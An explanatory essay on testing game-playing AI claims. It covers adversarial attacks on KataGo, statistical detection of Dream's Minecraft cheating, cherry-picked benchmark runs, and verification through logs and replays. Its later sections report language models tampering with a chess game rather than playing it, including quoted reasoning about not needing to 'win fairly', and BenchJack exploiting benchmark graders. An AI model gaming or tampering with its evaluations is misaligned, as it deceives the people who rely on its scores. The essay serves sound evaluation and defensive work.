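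DeepMind had a good reason to do this. Its agents trained in a league, where new agents learned to beat the existing ones, and DeepMind then picked the group that was hardest to exploit as a whole. A mixture of agents with different strategies is harder to prepare for than one agent, and it is reasonable to call the mixture the player. But then the 5–0 result is weak evidence of how any single agent would do against someone who could play it repeatedly.

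In January 2019, MaNa won one live game against a new AlphaStar agent. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) describes how MaNa kept threatening AlphaStar's base and drawing its forces back to defend. AlphaStar responded in the same poor way each time, so MaNa could exploit the weakness within a single game. AlphaStar's economy fell behind while MaNa built a stronger army, which then destroyed the base.

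This is good evidence that the agent had a habit an expert could exploit, but weak evidence about AlphaStar in general. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the agent, which had to use the camera, as a prototype trained for only seven days. Nobody knows whether more training would have removed the habit, or whether the December agents shared it. A series of ten games against each agent could have answered the second question.

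### A losing pattern in a superhuman Go program

The board game Go is a cleaner case because hand speed and camera views play no part. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a connected group is captured when the opponent's stones fill every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019, plays far better than any human champion in normal games.

Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how that copy would respond in any position, but it couldn't inspect KataGo's neural network. The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then restricted when KataGo could pass, and the attack lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version.

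A new attacker trained against that version found a much more serious weakness. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 possibilities per move, enough to play better than the best humans. When KataGo examined 10 million possibilities per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

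But the attacker is bad at Go. Tony Wang, a novice on the research team, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another. So a novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. No single rating can describe these results, because it would have to rank the novice above the professionals.

Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* describes Pelrine as a strong amateur player. Without a computer's help, Pelrine used the method against the strongest bot available on the Go server KGS, a version of KataGo, and won 14 of 15 games. *Human games*, the team's record, shows that Pelrine captured the ring in the remaining game but lost because the bot had enough points elsewhere. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start,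 with which a top human would almost never lose to anyone.

The exact win rate is uncertain after only fifteen games, but it is very unlikely to be below about two thirds. The result also shows that the weakness is easy to exploit once someone knows it. Enthusiasts and professionals had been practising with KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had used it. Years without a known exploit are therefore little evidence that a program or a scoring rule has no weakness.

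### Repairs that stopped only the known attack

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, started from positions that contained a ring. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that examined only 32 possibilities per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version when that version examined 4,096 possibilities per move.

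In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, including a later stage of Wu's. The last column gives results against programs that examined 65,536 possibilities per move.

| Defence | Games lost to attacks already known | Games lost to a newly trained attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice on positions that people had prepared | None | 56% |
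| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then training the program to resist it | A few per cent | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, a vision transformer | 2.5% (at 512 possibilities per move) | 78% |

If tested only against the known attacks, all three programs would have looked nearly safe. The third defence showed that the weakness did not come from KataGo's type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from training by self-play, because a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore positions that its own style avoids.

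The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the program from the nine-round experiment when the program considered 512 possibilities per move, but only 4% when it considered 4,096. More search also helped the December 2023 version of KataGo. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that a new attack beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 possibilities and 27% at 65,536. Losing 27% of games to a player that novices can beat is still a very poor result.

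Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with a different shape or different stones inside. People find these variations about equally easy to answer. In one entirely new attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stopped it from taking one back. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo considered 512 possibilities per move.

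In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method, MADRID, which searches directly for situations where a program fails instead of training an attacker first. Faster searches could give defenders many more examples to train on, although they would help attackers too. The results in the table are for programs from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how the current KataGo would do.

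### Are people any harder to exploit?

One objection is that this standard is unfair because people have exploitable habits too. After losing to AlphaStar, MaNa said that much of his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. Human champions also don't have to face opponents who have played unlimited practice games against an exact copy of them.

The objection about access is a good reason to report how an attack was found, but it doesn't account for Pelrine's wins, which needed no access to the bot's workings. The more important difference is whether a player adapts after the first loss. Suppose a strategy beats an unprepared player 90% of the time. The first game would hardly distinguish a person from a program, since both would probably lose it. Over 20 games, though, a person who works out how to counter the strategy after three games and wins every game from then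 on wins at least 17, while a program that never changes wins about two.

People don't always adapt that quickly, and some weaknesses, such as slow reactions, may never go away. But Tseng and colleagues say that even novices can easily learn to defend against the ring attack. KataGo had trained on many examples of it and still failed when the ring changed shape.

Developers can also adapt a program after it loses. In 2017 the professional Pajkatt beat OpenAI's one-on-one program by buying a magic wand unusually early. OpenAI added that purchase to the program's training, and the program went on to beat stronger players that week. Those wins are evidence of what the program and its developers can do together. Tseng and colleagues suggest having the program update itself while an attacker is still learning. A tester could measure the benefit by counting how many games it takes before a winning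 trick stops working.

### Paying people to win

The tester should first keep one version of the program open to challengers for several weeks and make recordings of its games public. The win rate for each week matters more than the overall rate. If a program wins 99%, 98%, 92% and then 71% of its games in four equally busy weeks, the average is 90%, but the decline suggests that a strategy for beating it is spreading.

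Some opponents should play long matches, say 20 games each, against the same version of the program, and the tester should report the results by game number. A program that wins most first games but loses most twentieth games has a weakness that single games would not reveal. If the program learns or its developers change it between games, the tester should say so.

Paying people who are good at finding weaknesses also helps. If each ordinary opponent has a 1% chance of finding one, the tester needs 299 of them for a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. If each expert has a 30% chance, nine are enough. The prize should go to anyone who wins, for example, eight games out of ten rather than a single game, because a program that wins 99% of its games will lose one now and then by chance. After each repair, the experts need to look for new attacks as well as retry the old one.

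The published result should include the program's worst win rate next to its average, with details of which opponent held it to that rate, how long they searched for weaknesses and what access they had to the program. For KataGo, this would mean listing its record against professionals together with its one win in 15 games against Pelrine. Someone who wants a strong practice partner can rely mostly on the record against professionals, but anyone who claims that the program plays Go better than any human has to account for its losses to Pelrine.

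## Checking how runs were chosen and whether they are genuine

Someone chooses which runs to publish, so a score may be genuine but unrepresentative, such as the luckiest of a hundred attempts. It may also be fake because someone altered the game. A tester can detect both problems more easily with a full record of every attempt than with a video of the best one.

### Dream's lucky trades

*Minecraft* is a game about exploring a randomly generated world and making things from what it contains. To reach the final boss, a speedrunner needs up to 12 "eyes of ender", each made from an ender pearl and the powder of a blaze rod. In version 1.16, the fastest way to get pearls was to trade gold with creatures called piglins, which give random items in return. Each trade has a 20 in 423 chance, or 4.73%, of giving pearls. Killing a monster called a blaze yields a rod half the time.

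In October 2020 the YouTuber Dream submitted a run that ranked fifth, according to *What happened to Dream Minecraft*. Members of the speedrunning community then counted the trades and kills in six consecutive livestreams of his attempts. The Minecraft Speedrunning Team's *Dream Investigation Results* (2020) gives the totals.

| Event | Tries | Expected successes | Actual successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
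| Trade that gives pearls | 262 | 12.4 | 42 |
| Blaze that drops a rod | 305 | 152.5 | 211 |

Runners give up on unlucky runs, so a record run is usually lucky. The moderators avoided this bias by counting every trade and kill in all six streams, not just those in the run Dream submitted. Dream's rates were also far above those of other top runners.

The moderators used the binomial distribution, which applies when each try either succeeds or fails and the tries don't affect each other. The probability of exactly *k* successes in *n* tries, each with a chance *p* of success, is

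P(*k*) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *pᵏ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For example, the chance of exactly 6 heads in 10 coin flips is 20.5%. But to judge whether a result is suspiciously good, an investigator needs the chance of doing at least that well. They add the probabilities for 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 heads, which gives 37.7%. The same method gives a chance of about 1 in 177 billion for 42 or more pearl trades, and 1 in 114 billion for 211 or more rods.

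### Allowing for the choice of evidence

These figures overstate the case against Dream, because people examined these streams only after noticing that they looked lucky. To correct for this, the moderators imagined an investigator, Shifty Sam, who wants to frame Dream. Sam stops counting at the most damaging moment, picks the most suspicious series of streams, and picks Dream out of all the runners. The moderators then calculated how likely Sam would be to find evidence this strong against an honest player.

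If an event has probability *p*, the chance that it happens at least once in *m* independent trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵐ*, which is roughly *m* × *p* when *p* is tiny. Dream had made 11 streams, which contain 11 × 12 / 2 = 66 possible series of consecutive streams, so this correction multiplies the probability of the result by about 66. The moderators also allowed for 1,000 runners.

| Calculation | Pearls | Rods |
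| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 1 in 177 billion | 1 in 114 billion |
| Worst possible moment to stop counting | 1 in 82 billion | 1 in 21 billion |
| Most suspicious of 66 series of streams | 1 in 1.2 billion | Not applied |
| Luckiest of 1,000 runners | 1 in 1.2 million | Not applied |

The moderators then combined the two results using Fisher's method, which gives the probability that two chance results would have a product as small as the one observed. Just multiplying the probabilities would exaggerate how unlikely the results were together, since two ordinary results with probabilities of 0.5 multiply to 0.25. For a product *q*, Fisher's method gives *q* × (1 − ln *q*), so a product of 0.25 becomes 0.60. For Dream's pearls and rods, it gives about 1 in 680 trillion.

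Sam might also have checked other kinds of luck and reported only the two best. To correct for this, the moderators assumed there were ten kinds of random event worth checking, which gives 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, and multiplied the probability by 90. The final probability is about 1 in 7.5 trillion.

They did not apply the corrections for streams and runners to the rods, because people had looked at the rods only after noticing the pearls. A sceptic might reject that reasoning and apply the same corrections to both, which would change the final figure to about 1 in 160 million. Even after this huge change, luck alone is not a plausible explanation for Dream's results.

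Each figure is a generous estimate of how likely such luck would be for anyone in the community if the game were working normally, not the probability that Dream was innocent. To judge whether someone altered the game, a reader also has to consider how common such alteration is. Suppose a reader had initially put the chance of any runner altering these drops at only one in a million. If an altered game would produce numbers like these, that reader would now have to consider alteration about 7.5 million times more likely than luck using the moderators' figure, and about 160 times more likely using the sceptic's.

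The Minecraft Speedrunning Team also read the game's code to see whether an ordinary glitch could be responsible. Trades and blaze drops use separate random number generators, and the game creates a new generator for every blaze. A glitch would have had to help Dream with both, in six separate sessions, without helping other runners. The team concluded that someone had modified the game.

### The rebuttal and the admission

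Dot Esports reports that Dream objected to the sample because it left out five other streams and thousands of runs played offline. The five streams matter because they gave Dream more chances to look suspicious, but the moderators had allowed for all 11 streams. Dream's luck in those five is irrelevant, since bad luck on one day doesn't make good luck on another more likely. The offline runs matter even less, because nobody could have picked suspicious evidence from games they hadn't seen.

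Dream then hired an astrophysicist to write a rebuttal, which the moderators rejected, according to Smith in *Dream’s report on cheating accusations rejected by Minecraft Speedrunning team*. One of the rebuttal's arguments, as described in *mc_sim 0.1.0*, a hobbyist's simulation of the case, was that runners stop trading once they have enough pearls. Each run therefore tends to end on a success, which the binomial distribution doesn't account for.

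This makes little difference when someone adds up many runs. If a person flips a coin until it lands heads and then starts a new round, every round ends with heads. Over all the rounds, the coin still lands heads about half the time, because stopping doesn't change the next flip. Only the last round can bias the total. The moderators' correction for the worst possible stopping point made the pearl result only about twice as likely and the rod result about five times as likely.

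The physical evidence was much less useful. Dream gave the moderators files from the computer, but Defector's *Let’s Dive Into This Minecraft YouTuber Speedrunning Drama* explains that they pointed out anyone could have changed the files in the ten days between the run and the start of the investigation. The moderators also couldn't replay the game to check the drops, because *Minecraft* took its random numbers partly from the computer's clock, measured in billionths of a second. If the game had saved its seeds and Dream's inputs as he played, running them on an unmodified copy could have shown whether the drops were genuine without any statistics.

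In 2021 Dream admitted that a modification had been running but claimed not to have known about it, according to a headline reproduced in *What happened to Dream Minecraft*. The admission supports the moderators' conclusion that the game had been modified. Their test could not have shown whether Dream knew, because the drops would be the same either way.

### Keeping the best of several AI runs

Shifty Sam chose evidence to make an honest player look guilty. An AI developer can use the same trick to make an average system look excellent, without altering anything. Suppose a system's scores vary from run to run in a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. If the developer runs it several times and publishes only the best result, the published score will on average be:

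| Number of runs | Average published score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 65.6 |
| 5 | 71.6 |
| 10 | 75.4 |

The system is equally good in every row. A rival with a true average of 65 would usually appear worse if its only run were compared with this system's best of five.

A developer who picks the best attempt at each game inflates the score much more than one who picks the best complete run. Suppose a benchmark has 25 games, and the numbers above describe the scores on each game. If the results vary independently, the average over all 25 games has a standard deviation of only 2. Keeping the best of five complete runs then gives about 62.3, but keeping the best of five attempts at each game still gives 71.6, because it combines the lucky results from every run.

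Real AI scores can vary even more than this. *When the harness decides success* (2026), a study of agents playing ARC-AGI-3 games, lists every run and whether it counted. Three runs of one setup on the game ft09 scored 28.57, 71.43 and 18.06. Their average is 39.4, so reporting only the best run would have nearly doubled the score.

The first two runs ended in agent errors. Under the rules fixed beforehand, the second would have counted, but the study applied another rule and counted the third, which scored 18.06. Changing which run counts is normally a warning sign, and a lower score can still be convenient for the researchers, since it makes competing setups look better. But the full list of runs is public, so readers can redo the comparison with whichever run they think should count.

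Averages over many games are steadier but still uncertain. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) compared original harnesses with versions that models had revised. The researchers chose three pairs beforehand, ran each harness three times on the same 20 held-out games, and kept every result. In one pair, the revised harness scored 1.15 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 9.64 points lower to 7.33 points higher. Even after 120 plays across the two harnesses, it was unclear whether the revision had helped or hurt.

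That interval implies that the difference between the two harnesses had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points across repeated comparisons. If the researchers had made five comparisons and published the most favourable, they would typically have reported that the revision improved the score by nearly 3 points.

### Schema's second attempts

Schema's score of 98.98% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games also involved choosing between runs. Zeng and colleagues explain that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 played all the games first. If it scored below 80 on a game, a newer model, Fable 5, played that game again, and the higher score counted. GPT-5.6 Sol's 95.35% came from the same rule, but the second attempt used the same model at a higher reasoning setting.

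Zeng and colleagues disclosed the rule next to the scores, applied it to every game, and stated that ARC Prize had not verified the results, so a careful reader would not be misled. But the 98.98% is the score of a procedure that uses both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and the result doesn't support quoting it as the score of either model.

The rule can also raise a score when the system has not improved between attempts, because it replays only the low scores. Suppose a system scores 100 on a game 70% of the time and 40 the rest of the time, so it averages 82. If it replays the game once after each 40 and keeps the higher score, it ends up with 40 only 9% of the time, when both attempts score 40. Its average rises to 94.6.

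One could defend the rule as a sensible way to save money, since a company might try a cheap model first and pay for a stronger one only if the first fails. This is a good argument for measuring the whole procedure, but then the moves from the failed attempt should count too. Suppose the first model uses three times the human number of moves on a level without finishing it, and the second then finishes it in the human number. The second attempt alone scores 100%, but counting the moves from both attempts gives (1/4)², or about 6%. The company would also need to know that the first attempt had failed, which the score shows on the public games but which is harder to tell on the many real problems that have no score.

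How much the second attempts contributed depends on how low the first ones scored, how many games needed a rerun, and how much of the improvement came from the stronger model or setting. Running Fable 5 once on all 25 games would help measure the last of these. *Schema* (2026), a later paper on the harness, used a better rule to select games for testing the harness's individual parts. It used the ten games whose human baselines contain the most actions, a choice that doesn't depend on how well the agent did.

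Leaving out games can mislead as much as choosing between attempts. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that ARC Prize withheld one score for the model Gemini 4 Carbon because the run had completed only 30 of the 55 semi-private games. That was the right decision, because a model that averaged 60% on 30 games could score anywhere from 33% to 78% on all 55, depending on the other 25.

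### When the player tampers with the test

Dream's modification changed the game before anyone played it, but an AI agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to interfere with a game while playing. In a 2025 study, Palisade Research told language models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any of them. Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser* that the models played as black and could write out their reasoning before each move.

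Over hundreds of chess games, some of the models tampered with the game instead of trying to win by playing. Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it’s losing* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview tried this in 37% of games and DeepSeek R1 in about one in ten. Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried it only after the researchers nudged them towards it. These rates include failed attempts, and the researchers had set a task that the models could hardly complete honestly. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the same models would tamper with a game they could win, and even weaker evidence of how the models of late 2026 would behave.

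The study is much better evidence that a tester has to read the logs. A table of results would show a successful attempt as a win over one of the world's best chess programs, but one model's written reasoning described its task as winning, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". This is a clear case of specification gaming because the reasoning distinguished the instruction from what the researchers wanted.

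A reader can find behaviour this common by checking a random sample of logs. If 37% of games contain an attempt, seven games chosen at random give a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only 10% do, a 95% chance requires 29 games. Rare tampering is harder to catch this way, so the tester should also read the log of any win that seems too good for the player.

A larger audit suggests that many AI benchmarks would not stop a player from doing this. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that searches a benchmark for ways to score points without doing the tasks. The Berkeley team used it on ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, with more than 8,600 tasks in total, in areas such as software engineering and web browsing rather than video games. BenchJack found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without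 solving a single task.

This shows what a determined attacker could do, not that the published scores on these benchmarks are false. But the worst flaws were a few basic design mistakes, such as letting the agent work in the same environment as the software that grades it, which exposed almost every task at once. Game testers can avoid this by running the game and keeping the score on a computer the player can't access.

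Repairs only partly worked, as with KataGo. After one round of repairs, the original exploits almost stopped working, but when Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack again, the share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four of the benchmarks. After three rounds of attack and repair on four better-designed benchmarks, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks on each, and none on two of them. On the less well-designed benchmarks, patches weren't enough because the agent's access to the grading was part of the basic design.

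### What replays and logs can prove

A replay feeds the recorded moves back into the game to check that they produce the claimed score. This would expose an invented result, but it doesn't show where the moves came from. For example, a harness called Kepler, used with Claude Opus 5, scored 100% on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, and the benchmark's server verified the result. But according to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, these were final replays after development on the same games, so the server's check doesn't show that the system found the winning moves on a first attempt.

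Kepler's developer, Wu, also reported an earlier perfect run that was invalid because source code had leaked. A replay of that run could have looked flawless too, so to find such a leak, reviewers need a log of everything the agent read and ran, as well as its moves. Wu deserves credit for disclosing the leak, and sensibly recommends that developers report first attempts and costs.

Self-reported results rarely get this kind of check. ARC Prize says it won't independently verify entries on its community leaderboard "except in extraordinary cases", and encourages other people to examine them. This is understandable because checking takes time and money, but it means that a place on that leaderboard is not evidence that anyone has checked the run.

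AI can help with the reading. To study why two models failed at public games, ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each game and had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it. Reviewers could use the same method to find reasoning that mentions facts the player had no way of knowing. But Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which automated monitors missed cheating, so people should still read a random sample.

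### What to ask for before accepting a score

A tester should ask for six things:

| What to ask for | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Every attempt, including failed and abandoned ones | The published run was unusually good. |
| The planned number of runs and the rules for discarding one, written before the first run | The developer kept going until a good score appeared, or discarded bad results. |
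| A replay of every run | The moves don't produce the claimed score. |
| The seeds | The player got unusually easy random events, or the developer prepared for them. |
| Full logs of what the player saw, did and ran | The player tampered with the game or had outside help. |
| A rerun by someone with no stake in the result | The score depends on an error or on something only the developer has. |

The rules for discarding runs need the most care, because technical failures do happen. A rule such as "repeat any run that loses its connection" is fine if it applies to good and bad runs alike. If the developers meet a problem they hadn't planned for, they should decide what to do before looking at the score. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* reports that this was done after a failure in its first set of runs, but that the scores of three other runs were already known.

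The tester should choose the seeds after the developers have finished their software, and publish the seeds after the test so others can reproduce the games. The tester's computer should record the logs during the run, which avoids the problem with Dream's files.

Independent reruns are the best way to correct an inflated score because they give a better estimate of how well the system usually plays. But they are weak evidence that the developer picked the best run. Suppose a developer publishes a score of 72, and five independent reruns all score lower. This would happen half the time if the developer had kept the best of five runs, but it would still happen one time in six if 72 came from the developer's only run. Only the full list of attempts can show how the developer arrived at 72.
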